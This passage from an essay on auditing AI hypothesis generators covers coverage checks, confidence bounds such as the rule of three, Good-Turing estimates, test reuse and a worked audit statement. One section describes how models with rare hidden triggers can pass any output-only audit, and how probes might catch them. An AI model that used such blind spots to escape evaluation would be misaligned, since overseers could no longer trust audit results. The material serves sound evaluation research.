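where |*S*| is the number of states the GFlowNet can pass through, *L* is the length of a path and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For causal graphs, each state is a graph. Going from five variables to ten raises the maximum path from 10 arrows to 45, and with δ at 5% the limit grows by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁵. A network that learns general patterns may need far fewer samples than this, so the result doesn't predict failure. But it gives no reason to expect that a training budget sufficient for five variables will do for ten.

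### Checking a fragment of the large language

A better approach is to test the generator in the large language but compare it with an exact reference for only part of that language. For causal graphs on ten variables, an auditor could easily list all 117,331 graphs with at most three arrows.

The auditor scores each graph in the fragment and calculates how often the generator should propose each one relative to the others. The sum of all scores in the language cancels, as it does in the subset comparisons described earlier. *Signal from Structure* (2026) already uses those comparisons in place of exact distances to judge how well GFlowNets learn distributions over graphs. Unlike a trend, this test has the same generator, data and language as real use.

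Auditing a generator on a small fragment of a theory language assumes that coverage inside the fragment resembles coverage outside it. This assumption is weak because fragments small enough to list usually contain the shortest hypotheses. For example, a generator that correctly handles every graph with up to three arrows but never proposes a larger one would have no error on a fragment limited to those graphs. HypoSpace found a milder form of this bias.

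The auditor can partly fix this by also checking how often the generator proposes anything from the fragment. Suppose the fragment's scores add up to 2 and 40% of the generator's proposals fall inside it. If the generator is faithful, all the scores in the language must add up to 2 / 0.4 = 5, which leaves 3 for everything outside the fragment. If a search then finds hypotheses outside the fragment with scores totaling 4, the generator must be proposing such hypotheses too rarely. The generator that never leaves the fragment could be faithful only if every hypothesis outside the fragment scored zero, so finding one with a positive score would show that it isn't faithful.

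### Scoring hypotheses from outside the fragment

An auditor can score any given long hypothesis by the same rule as the short ones, even though nobody can list all the long ones. The auditor can therefore collect long hypotheses from a reference sampler or from experts and apply the earlier ratio check, comparing each with a short hypothesis that the generator proposes.

This approach tests long hypotheses directly, so it doesn't have to assume that they behave like short ones. But it relies on the auditor's source to supply the long hypotheses that matter. Random sampling will rarely find them, since nearly every ten-arrow graph fits the data badly, and a search that changes one arrow at a time may stay near the graphs it already has. So, as with any reference sampler, finding no hypotheses that the generator missed is only weak evidence of coverage.

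Of these approaches, scoring outside hypotheses seems the most useful for finding faults, and the fragment comparison complements it well because it is exact where it applies. A trend is the easiest to measure but the least trustworthy when the gap between the small and large languages is wide.

### Theories the language cannot express

All these checks stay within the generator's own language, so none can detect a true theory that the language cannot express.

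Philosophers have long debated whether to believe the best available explanation when better ones may be missing. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen argued that the best available hypothesis may be "the best of a bad lot". A comparison shows only that one hypothesis beats its listed rivals. To conclude that it is true, we must also assume that no explanation we failed to think of is as good as the best one we have. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) states this premise explicitly.

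Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts one of van Fraassen's examples. Somebody hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and finds that some cheese has disappeared. The person considers three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it is very improbable, and the person has not considered the much likelier explanation that there is a mouse.

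Peter Lipton replied that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless their background theories were roughly true. Since earlier scientists generated and ranked those background theories too, scientists must also be good at generating true theories. Dellsén answers that this confuses reliably ranking theories by the evidence with reliably ranking them by closeness to the truth. Scientists can rank theories correctly by the evidence even if their background theories are badly wrong, because evidence can be misleading. Until the 1950s or 1960s, for instance, the evidence arguably favored fixed continents over continental drift. Ranking by closeness to the truth would require true background theories, but nobody can do that directly.

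Jonah Schupbach defends the inference differently. He thinks a bad list is not the fault of the rule for choosing from it, just as a false conclusion drawn from false premises is not the fault of a valid deduction. Dellsén replies that the cases differ because every premise in the mouse example is true. The person did hear the noises, and the prank is the best explanation on the list, yet the conclusion is still improbable. For a theory generator, Schupbach is right to place the fault in the generator rather than the scorer, but that doesn't make the system's answer any more reliable.

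Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, instead changes the rule to allow an inference to the best explanation only when one has certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. Evidence of coverage from an audit could help justify such beliefs. But an audit of only the easily available explanations could miss a dangerous hypothesis that isn't among them.

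### Unconceived alternatives

Van Fraassen's argument shows only that the right theory might be missing. Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that it often is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he holds that scientists in nearly every field have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence already supported. When Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, for example, the available evidence also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford concludes that our best theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

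Philip Kitcher answers general worries about rival theories by asking for an actual rival, which scientists can then assess. This policy is sensible for scientists who can revise a theory later. It works less well for a guardrail, because people may only discover that a theory was missing after an accident that the theory would have predicted.

Another reply is that Stanford's examples don't show how likely missing rivals are today. Dellsén's *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* argues that the probability depends on how scientific communities are organized and how long ago scientists accepted the theory. A rival becomes less likely the longer many people have looked for one without success. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* maintains that history provides no evidence of plausible missing rivals in particular fields, but it puts the main burden on those who believe current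 theories to give evidence that such rivals are unlikely. The same burden seems right for a theory generator, so whoever relies on its list should have some evidence that the list is complete, rather than waiting for an auditor to name what is missing.

### Reserving probability for "none of the above"

Keeping some probability for theories outside the language is an obvious precaution, but as noted earlier, nobody can compute how well "something else" predicts the data. Lipton's first reply to van Fraassen has a related problem. He suggested comparing a hypothesis with its negation, since together they cover every possibility. Dellsén objects with the example of someone who comes home to a broken lock and overturned furniture. "There was a break-in" explains this, but "there was no break-in" explains nothing, so the comparison always favors the break-in.

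The reserve doesn't help much with decisions either, even if its size is right. In the guardrail example, suppose D is missing and the system reserves 5% for unknown theories, which happens to be D's true posterior. Hypotheses A, B and C contribute 1.3 percentage points to the estimated risk. The reserve contributes 5% times the probability of harm under the unknown theories, so the estimate can be anything from 1.3% to 6.3%. With a 3% threshold, the guardrail should block the action if that probability is above 34%. But the reserve doesn't include the missing theories' predictions, so the system can't calculate the probability. If it assumes that harm is certain under the unknown theories, it will estimate at least a 5% risk for every action and block them all.

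Experiments can sometimes reveal that the language is inadequate. In the earlier example, an unmeasured variable affects two measured ones, but the language can represent their correlation only as an arrow between them. More observations of the same kind won't expose the mistake, but changing each measured variable in turn will if neither change affects the other variable. The auditor then has reason to extend the language rather than keep searching it, even though the unmeasured variable hasn't been identified.

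### Does preference training narrow the proposals?

Dellsén's argument about the absence of rivals relies on a community of people searching for them. Running many language models may not provide a similar community, because they may all propose much the same things. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward the answers human judges prefer, makes this worse. If the judges prefer familiar ideas, the model will propose unfamiliar ones less often. Having other AI systems criticize and rank the proposals doesn't correct this, because they can choose only among ideas the model has already produced.

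Bisht and colleagues tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI on 50 papers about AI in materials science and 52 biology papers. One task, which should produce similar answers, was to infer a paper's hypothesis from a summary of its experiments. The other, which should allow more variety, was to read the whole paper and propose a new hypothesis. Each model did each task ten times per paper, producing 24,480 hypotheses in total. The researchers converted the answers to vectors and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

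| New hypotheses compared | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Models from different providers, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

They also estimated the effective number of distinct ideas in sets of ten hypotheses. In materials science, ten answers from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten answers from ten different models contained 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 and 7.4, so even unrelated hypotheses don't reach ten on this scale.

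This is good evidence that using several models adds less variety than one might hope, which matters to an auditor who wants to use one language model to check another. It is weaker evidence that the models omit hypotheses they should cover. Hypotheses about the same paper should resemble one another, and the prompt asked for only one, based on a gap or open question in the paper. Nothing steered the models away from the most obvious gap, and the experiment didn't include human scientists for comparison. Hypotheses with similar vectors can also differ in important ways, since "the drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" use nearly the same words.

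The experiment also doesn't show that preference training caused the similarity, because it didn't include models from before that training. The models presumably learned from much of the same scientific literature, which could explain the similarity by itself. Bisht and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with narrowing, and cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues as evidence that preference training reduces the variety of outputs.

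An auditor could use HypoSpace to help settle the question by giving its problems to two versions of the same model, one from before preference training and one from after, with the same number of draws. The earlier version may be worse at following instructions, so the auditor should compare how many distinct hypotheses each version finds per 100 valid proposals. If the later version finds fewer, and especially if the ones it misses are mostly long or unfamiliar, preference training has narrowed its search.

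## What can a finite number of tests certify?

However an auditor chooses the test cases, the audit ends with a number of tests and a number of misses. Arithmetic partly determines what the auditor can conclude from these counts, and the auditor can often conclude little about rare failures.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a generator misses the correct hypothesis in a share *p* of cases, and an auditor runs *n* independent tests. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean record would be surprising, so the auditor can rule out every *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The largest *p* that remains satisfies

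(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

After 300 clean tests, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1%. A generator that misses exactly 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests 4.9% of the time. Showing that the miss rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests, or 5.7 years at one test per minute. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the same rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 50 operations without that complication, a surgeon can rule out only rates above 6%.

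The 95% means that an auditor who always uses this rule will state a limit that is too low in at most 5% of audits. It isn't the probability that this particular generator has a miss rate below 1%, which would also depend on what the auditor believed beforehand.

A very low target also requires more draws per test. Even a faithful generator needs 270 draws before its chance of missing a hypothesis with 5% posterior probability falls below one in a million.

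If the generator misses *k* of the *n* tests, the exact upper limit is the *p* at which *k* or fewer misses would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*) = 0.05

where *i* runs from 0 to *k*. This is the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval.

| Misses | Upper limit after 300 tests | Tests needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
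| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |
| 10 | 5.6% | about 1,690 |

The more familiar "plus or minus two standard errors" gives a margin of zero when there are no misses, so a generator would count as perfect after one successful test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for everyday use. The exact limit tends to be wider, which seems right for a certificate.

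All of this assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the same distribution as the cases the generator will be used on. If 300 tests are ten scenarios reworded 30 times each, and the generator handles every rewording of a scenario the same way, the auditor effectively has ten tests and the limit is 26%. The limit also applies only to the failure rate averaged over all cases. A generator that misses every hypothesis of a type that accounts for one case in 200 still has a 22% chance of passing 300 independent tests.

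### Estimating what a generator has yet to propose

An auditor can also look for signs of incompleteness in the proposals for a single data set. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, can be used here for the probability that the next proposal will be a new hypothesis. It equals the share of proposals so far whose hypothesis has appeared exactly once. If 40 hypotheses appear only once among 1,000 proposals, the estimate is 4%.

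To see why this works, suppose the generator proposes a hypothesis with probability *q*. It is absent from *N* draws with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the expected total probability of all unseen hypotheses is Σ*q*(1 − *q*)^*N*. It appears exactly once in *N* + 1 draws with probability (*N* + 1) × *q*(1 − *q*)^*N*. Summing this over all hypotheses gives the expected number that appear exactly once, and dividing that number by *N* + 1 gives Σ*q*(1 − *q*)^*N* again. *Forking* (2026) uses this identity to estimate how often a text will continue in a way absent from the training data.

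The estimate has a guarantee that doesn't depend on how many hypotheses there are. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), with probability at least 1 − γ the error is no more than

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / *N*)

With 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, the guarantee limits the error to 16 percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes about 257,000 draws. The guarantee limits only the absolute error, so an estimate of 0.1% could be off by a large factor. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution.

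For auditing omissions, the Good–Turing estimate's imprecision is a smaller problem than what it measures. It estimates the total probability that the generator gives to hypotheses it has not yet proposed, so a hypothesis it will never propose adds nothing. The earlier generator never proposes hypothesis D. After 1,000 draws, A, B and C have each appeared many times and no hypothesis has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. That is correct, because the generator has nothing new to propose, but its output still omits 5% of the posterior.

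Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, a study of how much language models know. They asked each model 3,000 times to name 50 human diseases, checked the answers against a medical catalog of 11,872, and used a smoothed version of Good–Turing to predict how many more would appear in 100 times as many queries. Qwen2.5-7B named 763 diseases, 6% of the catalog, and was predicted to name no more, so it had apparently named all it would in response to that prompt. ChatGPT-4o named 589 and was predicted to name another 507, for a total of 9%. A different prompt might have produced many of the others, but the estimate doesn't account for that.

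*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) draws a related distinction for systems that generate candidates, verify them, and retrain on the accepted ones. Good–Turing estimates the probability that the generator's next output is absent from a given batch. Progress depends on the probability that the output is valid and absent from every earlier batch. These probabilities can differ greatly, for instance if the generator keeps producing new nonsense. The paper also shows that retraining can lock a generator onto its early successes if nothing pulls it back toward its original distribution. The Good–Turing estimate would then probably fall as the generator's output narrowed, and an auditor could mistake this for progress toward complete coverage.

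A high Good–Turing estimate is still useful because it shows that the sampling budget is too small to reveal even the hypotheses the generator can propose.

### Counting collisions

Repeated proposals also give a rough idea of how many different hypotheses a generator can produce. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. If a generator chooses evenly among *n* hypotheses, a sample of *s* contains a repeat with probability of about

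1 − exp(−*s*² / 2*n*)

so repeats become likely once *s* is near √*n*.

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) used this to test image generators. A program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and people judged whether any were duplicates. For two face generators, batches of about 400 images contained a duplicate at least half the time. Arora and Zhang concluded that these generators could produce fewer than 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, though the formula gives about 115,000. A third generator needed batches of 1,000, which implies up to a million distinct images. The duplicates didn't closely match any training image, so the generators had not just memorized their training data.

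One popular item can make a generator's range look smaller than it is. If a generator produces a single image 10% of the time and never repeats any other, a batch of 20 contains a duplicate 61% of the time, however many images it can produce. Arora and Zhang reply that such a preference would be a fault in an image generator. That reply doesn't apply to theory generators, because a posterior can properly favor a few hypotheses. Two draws from the correct posterior over A to D match 43.5% of the time. Omitting D raises this to 47.9%, but an auditor who didn't already know the posterior would have no reason to find the higher rate suspicious.

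Frequent collisions are therefore evidence of a fault only when the posterior should be spread out, for example when there is little data and many graphs fit it equally well. Rare collisions show that a generator proposes many different hypotheses, but they may all be the wrong ones.

### Testing a whole distribution

An auditor who wants to check the proportions as well as the range of proposals faces a problem that computer scientists call distribution testing. The simplest version is to decide whether a sampler is uniform over *n* items or at least a distance *e* from uniform. The number of samples this takes is of order

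√*n* / *e*²

*Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) proves that counting collisions achieves this figure up to a constant factor. The square root comes from the birthday problem, since even and uneven samplers look alike until items start to repeat.

No trained network matches its target exactly, though, so this test may reject a generator for a trivial error. The auditor would prefer a test that accepts any generator within a small distance *e*₁ of its target and rejects any beyond a larger distance *e*₂. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of samples such a test needs. When *e*₁ is half of *e*₂, that number rises from order √*n* to order *n*/log *n*. The table applies the paper's formulas to causal graphs but leaves out constant factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

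| Variables | Possible graphs | Exact match or at least 0.1 away | Within 0.05 or at least 0.1 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29,281 | 17,000 samples | 90,000 samples |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹¹ samples | 2 × 10¹⁸ samples |

For ten variables, a tolerant test needs nearly as many samples as there are graphs. A small enough tolerance requires no extra samples, but by Canonne and colleagues' formula the limit in this case is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, far less than the error of any real network.

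These are worst-case figures, and the tests need far fewer samples if the target distribution concentrates on a few hypotheses. But the tests also assume that the auditor knows the correct probability of every hypothesis, and nobody knows these probabilities for ten variables. If the auditor has only samples from a perfect reference sampler, even the exact test then needs about 6 × 10¹³ samples. More computing power may not remove the difficulty in general. *Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States* (2025) ties the hardness of verifying such samplers to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist.

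### Reading the probabilities directly

An auditor who can see each proposal and also read its probability needs far fewer tests. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) compares auditing with and without access to these probabilities.

| Task | Samples only | Samples and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Test uniformity at distance *e* | √*n* / *e*² | 1 / *e* |
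| Tolerant test of uniformity | about *n* / log *n* | 1 / (*e*₂ − *e*₁)² |
| Estimate the number of possible outputs to within *e* × *n* | *n* / log *n* | 1 / *e*² |

The last column doesn't contain *n*. If *p* is the correct probability of a hypothesis and *q* is the generator's, the total variation distance between the two distributions equals the average of

max(0, 1 − *p*/*q*)

over the generator's own proposals. Each proposal contributes a number between 0 and 1, and 738 of them are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whether there are a thousand hypotheses or 10¹⁸.

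This method detects missing hypotheses without sampling them. The generator that omits D proposes A with probability 60/95 instead of 60%, so *p*/*q* is 0.95, as it is for B and C. Every proposal therefore contributes 0.05, which equals the omitted mass.

However, *p* depends on the sum of all the scores, *Z*. If the auditor has only unnormalized scores, dividing each by *q* gives 95 every time, the same false total that satisfied trajectory balance, when *Z* is 100. The auditor could bound the omitted mass with an independent upper estimate of *Z*, such as one from running annealed importance sampling in reverse on simulated data. If that estimate were 102, the omitted mass would probably be at most 1 − 95/102, or 6.9%.

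Probabilities help with individual hypotheses too. Showing by sampling that a generator proposes D less than once in a million draws takes about three million draws. If there is only one way to build D, a single calculation gives its probability. An auditor can then compute the chance of a miss in each test case instead of recording only whether one happened. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to harmful outputs. It shows that the largest probabilities of a harmful output in a sample of queries grow predictably with the number of queries, and uses this to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the volume tested. Such a forecast should work less well for omissions caused by a type of data missing from the sample.

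If developers won't reveal probabilities, an auditor can sometimes get part of the benefit by having the generator sample from a restricted set, as Barbarik does. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) extends that approach to estimating the distance between a known sampler and an unknown one, provided both can fix part of an object and sample the rest. A generator that builds graphs one arrow at a time might meet this condition.

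### Two generators with the same test results

Some failures are invisible to any audit based only on outputs. The proof compares a generator that is faithful on every input with one that is identical except on a rare set of inputs, *R*, where it omits the hypothesis that predicts harm. Suppose each test input falls in *R* with probability ε.

With probability (1 − ε)^*m*, none of *m* independent tests falls in *R*. The two generators then produce proposals with exactly the same probabilities, so any rule for passing or failing them treats both alike. Their chances of passing can therefore differ by at most

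1 − (1 − ε)^*m*

which is no more than *m* × ε. If *R* makes up one test in 10,000 and the auditor runs 300 tests, this is 3%. Any audit that passes the faithful generator 95% of the time must pass the faulty one at least 92% of the time.

If *R* makes up 20% of the cases in real use, the faulty generator omits the dangerous hypothesis in 20% of cases, while the faithful one never omits it. An auditor who has seen the same results from both must give both the same estimate, which will be wrong by at least 10 points for one of them. Allowing for the 3% chance that the tests hit *R*, the expected error is at least 9.7 points for one of the two. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a general bound of this kind, half as large, for AI systems whose behavior depends on a hidden trigger.

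This is consistent with the rule of three. The auditor needs about 3/ε tests, or 30,000 here, to have a 95% chance of hitting *R* at least once. The rule's guarantee applies only to the distribution the tests are drawn from, and *R* is 2,000 times as common in use as in the tests.

Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help if *R* has no pattern. Srivastava scatters the trigger inputs at random, so every new query has the same chance ε of hitting one. But the triggers are then just as rare in use, on average. To make them common in use but still unfindable, he needs a cryptographic construction in which only someone with a secret key can produce them.

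Ordinary omissions are unlikely to be hidden so well. Srivastava's everyday example is a self-driving car tested mostly in good weather and sold to somebody in a snowy region, and an auditor who thought of snow could test for that. He also says that his worst cases don't imply that typical models behave this way. The argument rules out a guarantee from outputs alone, but an auditor who has some idea of where the generator is weak can still look for omissions there.

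### Using the same tests twice

The calculations so far assume that nobody used the tests to improve the generator. Suppose developers submit 50 versions that each have a true miss rate of 1% and miss unrelated cases. Each version has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests without a miss, so there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If the developers deploy that version, they can't use the rule of three to claim 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%.

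If the developers fix the 50 versions in advance, the auditor can divide the permitted 5% error by 50. The limit becomes ln(50/0.05)/*n*, or about 6.9/*n*, so certifying a miss rate of at most 1% takes about 690 clean tests instead of 300.

Tests certify less if the developers learn from each result. If an auditor reveals which tests failed, the developers can patch those cases and pass without improving anything else. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) studies the more general problem of using one data set to answer a series of questions, each of which depends on earlier answers. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, and efficient methods can't do much better.

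Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). An analyst can do anything with one part of the data but can query the other part, the holdout, only through an algorithm. In one version, the algorithm compares the results on the two parts. If they roughly agree, it returns the result the analyst already had. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. So it reveals almost nothing new unless the analyst has overfitted. This protection eventually runs out, because the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size (*The Generic Holdout*, 2018).

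One of the proofs behind the reusable holdout depends on how short a description can capture everything the analyst has learned from it. By the same reasoning, an auditor who reports only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass need only divide the 5% by the number of permitted attempts. When the developers prepare their fifth version, for example, they have learned from the tests only that the first four failed, so their plan determines the whole sequence of versions in advance. With ten attempts, certifying a miss rate of 1% takes about 530 clean tests.

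Planted cases are easy to make, so the auditor should make new ones for every version. Reuse is a serious problem mainly for natural cases with verified explanations, which are scarce.

### Access to the inside of the generator

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query the system itself, partly because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That is a good reason to require output tests, but the two-generator argument shows that the results are faithful only for the kinds of input the auditor tries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues for two further kinds of access. Access to weights and internal activity allows stronger attacks and closer interpretation of the model, and access to code, training data and documentation helps auditors design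 more targeted tests.

Documents and code may be more valuable than draws from the generator for finding omissions. If the sampling code stops every formula at 20 symbols, the generator will never propose a longer one. An auditor can establish this by reading that line of code, but not from any number of draws. A description of the training simulator may show that it never broke two parts of a machine at once, so the auditor knows where to look for *R*.

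An auditor who has the model's weights can search for inputs on which the probability of a dangerous hypothesis drops sharply. This can find a failure much faster than random testing, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding a failure does not show how likely it is. The paper instead estimates how much probability lies in the region of the model's internal activity where the rare event occurs.

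An auditor might also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activity and flags inputs on which the generator is behaving differently. The auditor can correct for the probe's mistakes if its error rates are known. If a probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input and flags 18% of real inputs, the true share of inputs with different behavior is (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80, or 10%. Srivastava uses this correction to argue that probing avoids the limits on output tests. But his similar formula for the average loss on flagged inputs seems to be wrong. With the same probe and a trigger in 10% of inputs, it would give a loss of 0.56 when the true loss is 1 on trigger inputs and 0 on the rest. The idea may well work with a better formula, but measuring the probe's error rates would still require known examples of the behavior the auditor is worried about.

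### A worked audit statement

Suppose a generator of causal graphs will help diagnose factory faults, drawing 100 proposals per case. It misses when none of them matches the true explanation. The auditor plants graphs with up to ten arrows as the true explanations, simulates enough data from each to make it nearly certain, and runs 3,000 fresh tests on the final version of the generator, which misses in two of them.

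The auditor also has 200 reports of real breakdowns. The generator was trained on these reports, so they can't serve as tests, but they show how often real explanations fall outside the part of the language that the planted cases covered. Three of the 200 explanations did, two because they needed more than ten arrows and one because no graph could express it. The best classifier the auditor could train to tell planted cases from natural ones reached 52% accuracy, which by the earlier calculation suggests that the miss rates for planted and natural cases differ by at most four points.

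Let *u* be the upper limit on the planted miss rate, *g* the allowance for the gap between planted and natural cases, and *w* the upper limit on the share of real cases that fall outside the tested part of the language. In the worst case, the generator misses all of those. Its miss rate in use is then at most

*u* + *g* + *w*

| Source of error | Evidence | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling (*u*) | 2 misses in 3,000 planted tests | 0.24 points |
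| Planted and natural cases differ (*g*) | Assumed, on the strength of a classifier with 52% accuracy | 4.0 points |
| Untested part of the language (*w*) | 3 of 200 real explanations | 4.3 points |
| Total | | 8.6 points |

The limits *u* and *w* each use 97.5% confidence, so that both hold together at least 95% of the time. The auditor could therefore write:

> With 95% confidence, this version of the generator, given 100 draws, misses the true explanation in at most 8.6% of factory faults. This bound assumes that its miss rates on natural and planted cases differ by at most 4 percentage points within the tested part of the language, and that future faults resemble the 200 in the reports.

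The raw result was two misses in 3,000 tests, or 0.07%, but the justified upper limit on the miss rate is more than 100 times as high. More planted tests would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would lower the limit by only 0.24 points. The weakest figure is the four points for *g*, since a better classifier might reveal a larger gap. The figure for *w* may also be too low, because investigators are more likely to finish a report when the cause is simple. The limit applies only to how often the generator misses an explanation, so the amount of harm that the missed explanations predict must be measured separately.

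New natural cases would avoid the two larger allowances, but mechanics would have to take apart each machine to find the true explanation. If the generator recovered the explanation in each of 200 breakdowns it had not seen in training, and those breakdowns were a fair sample of future ones, the rule of three would put the limit at 1.5% without any planted tests.
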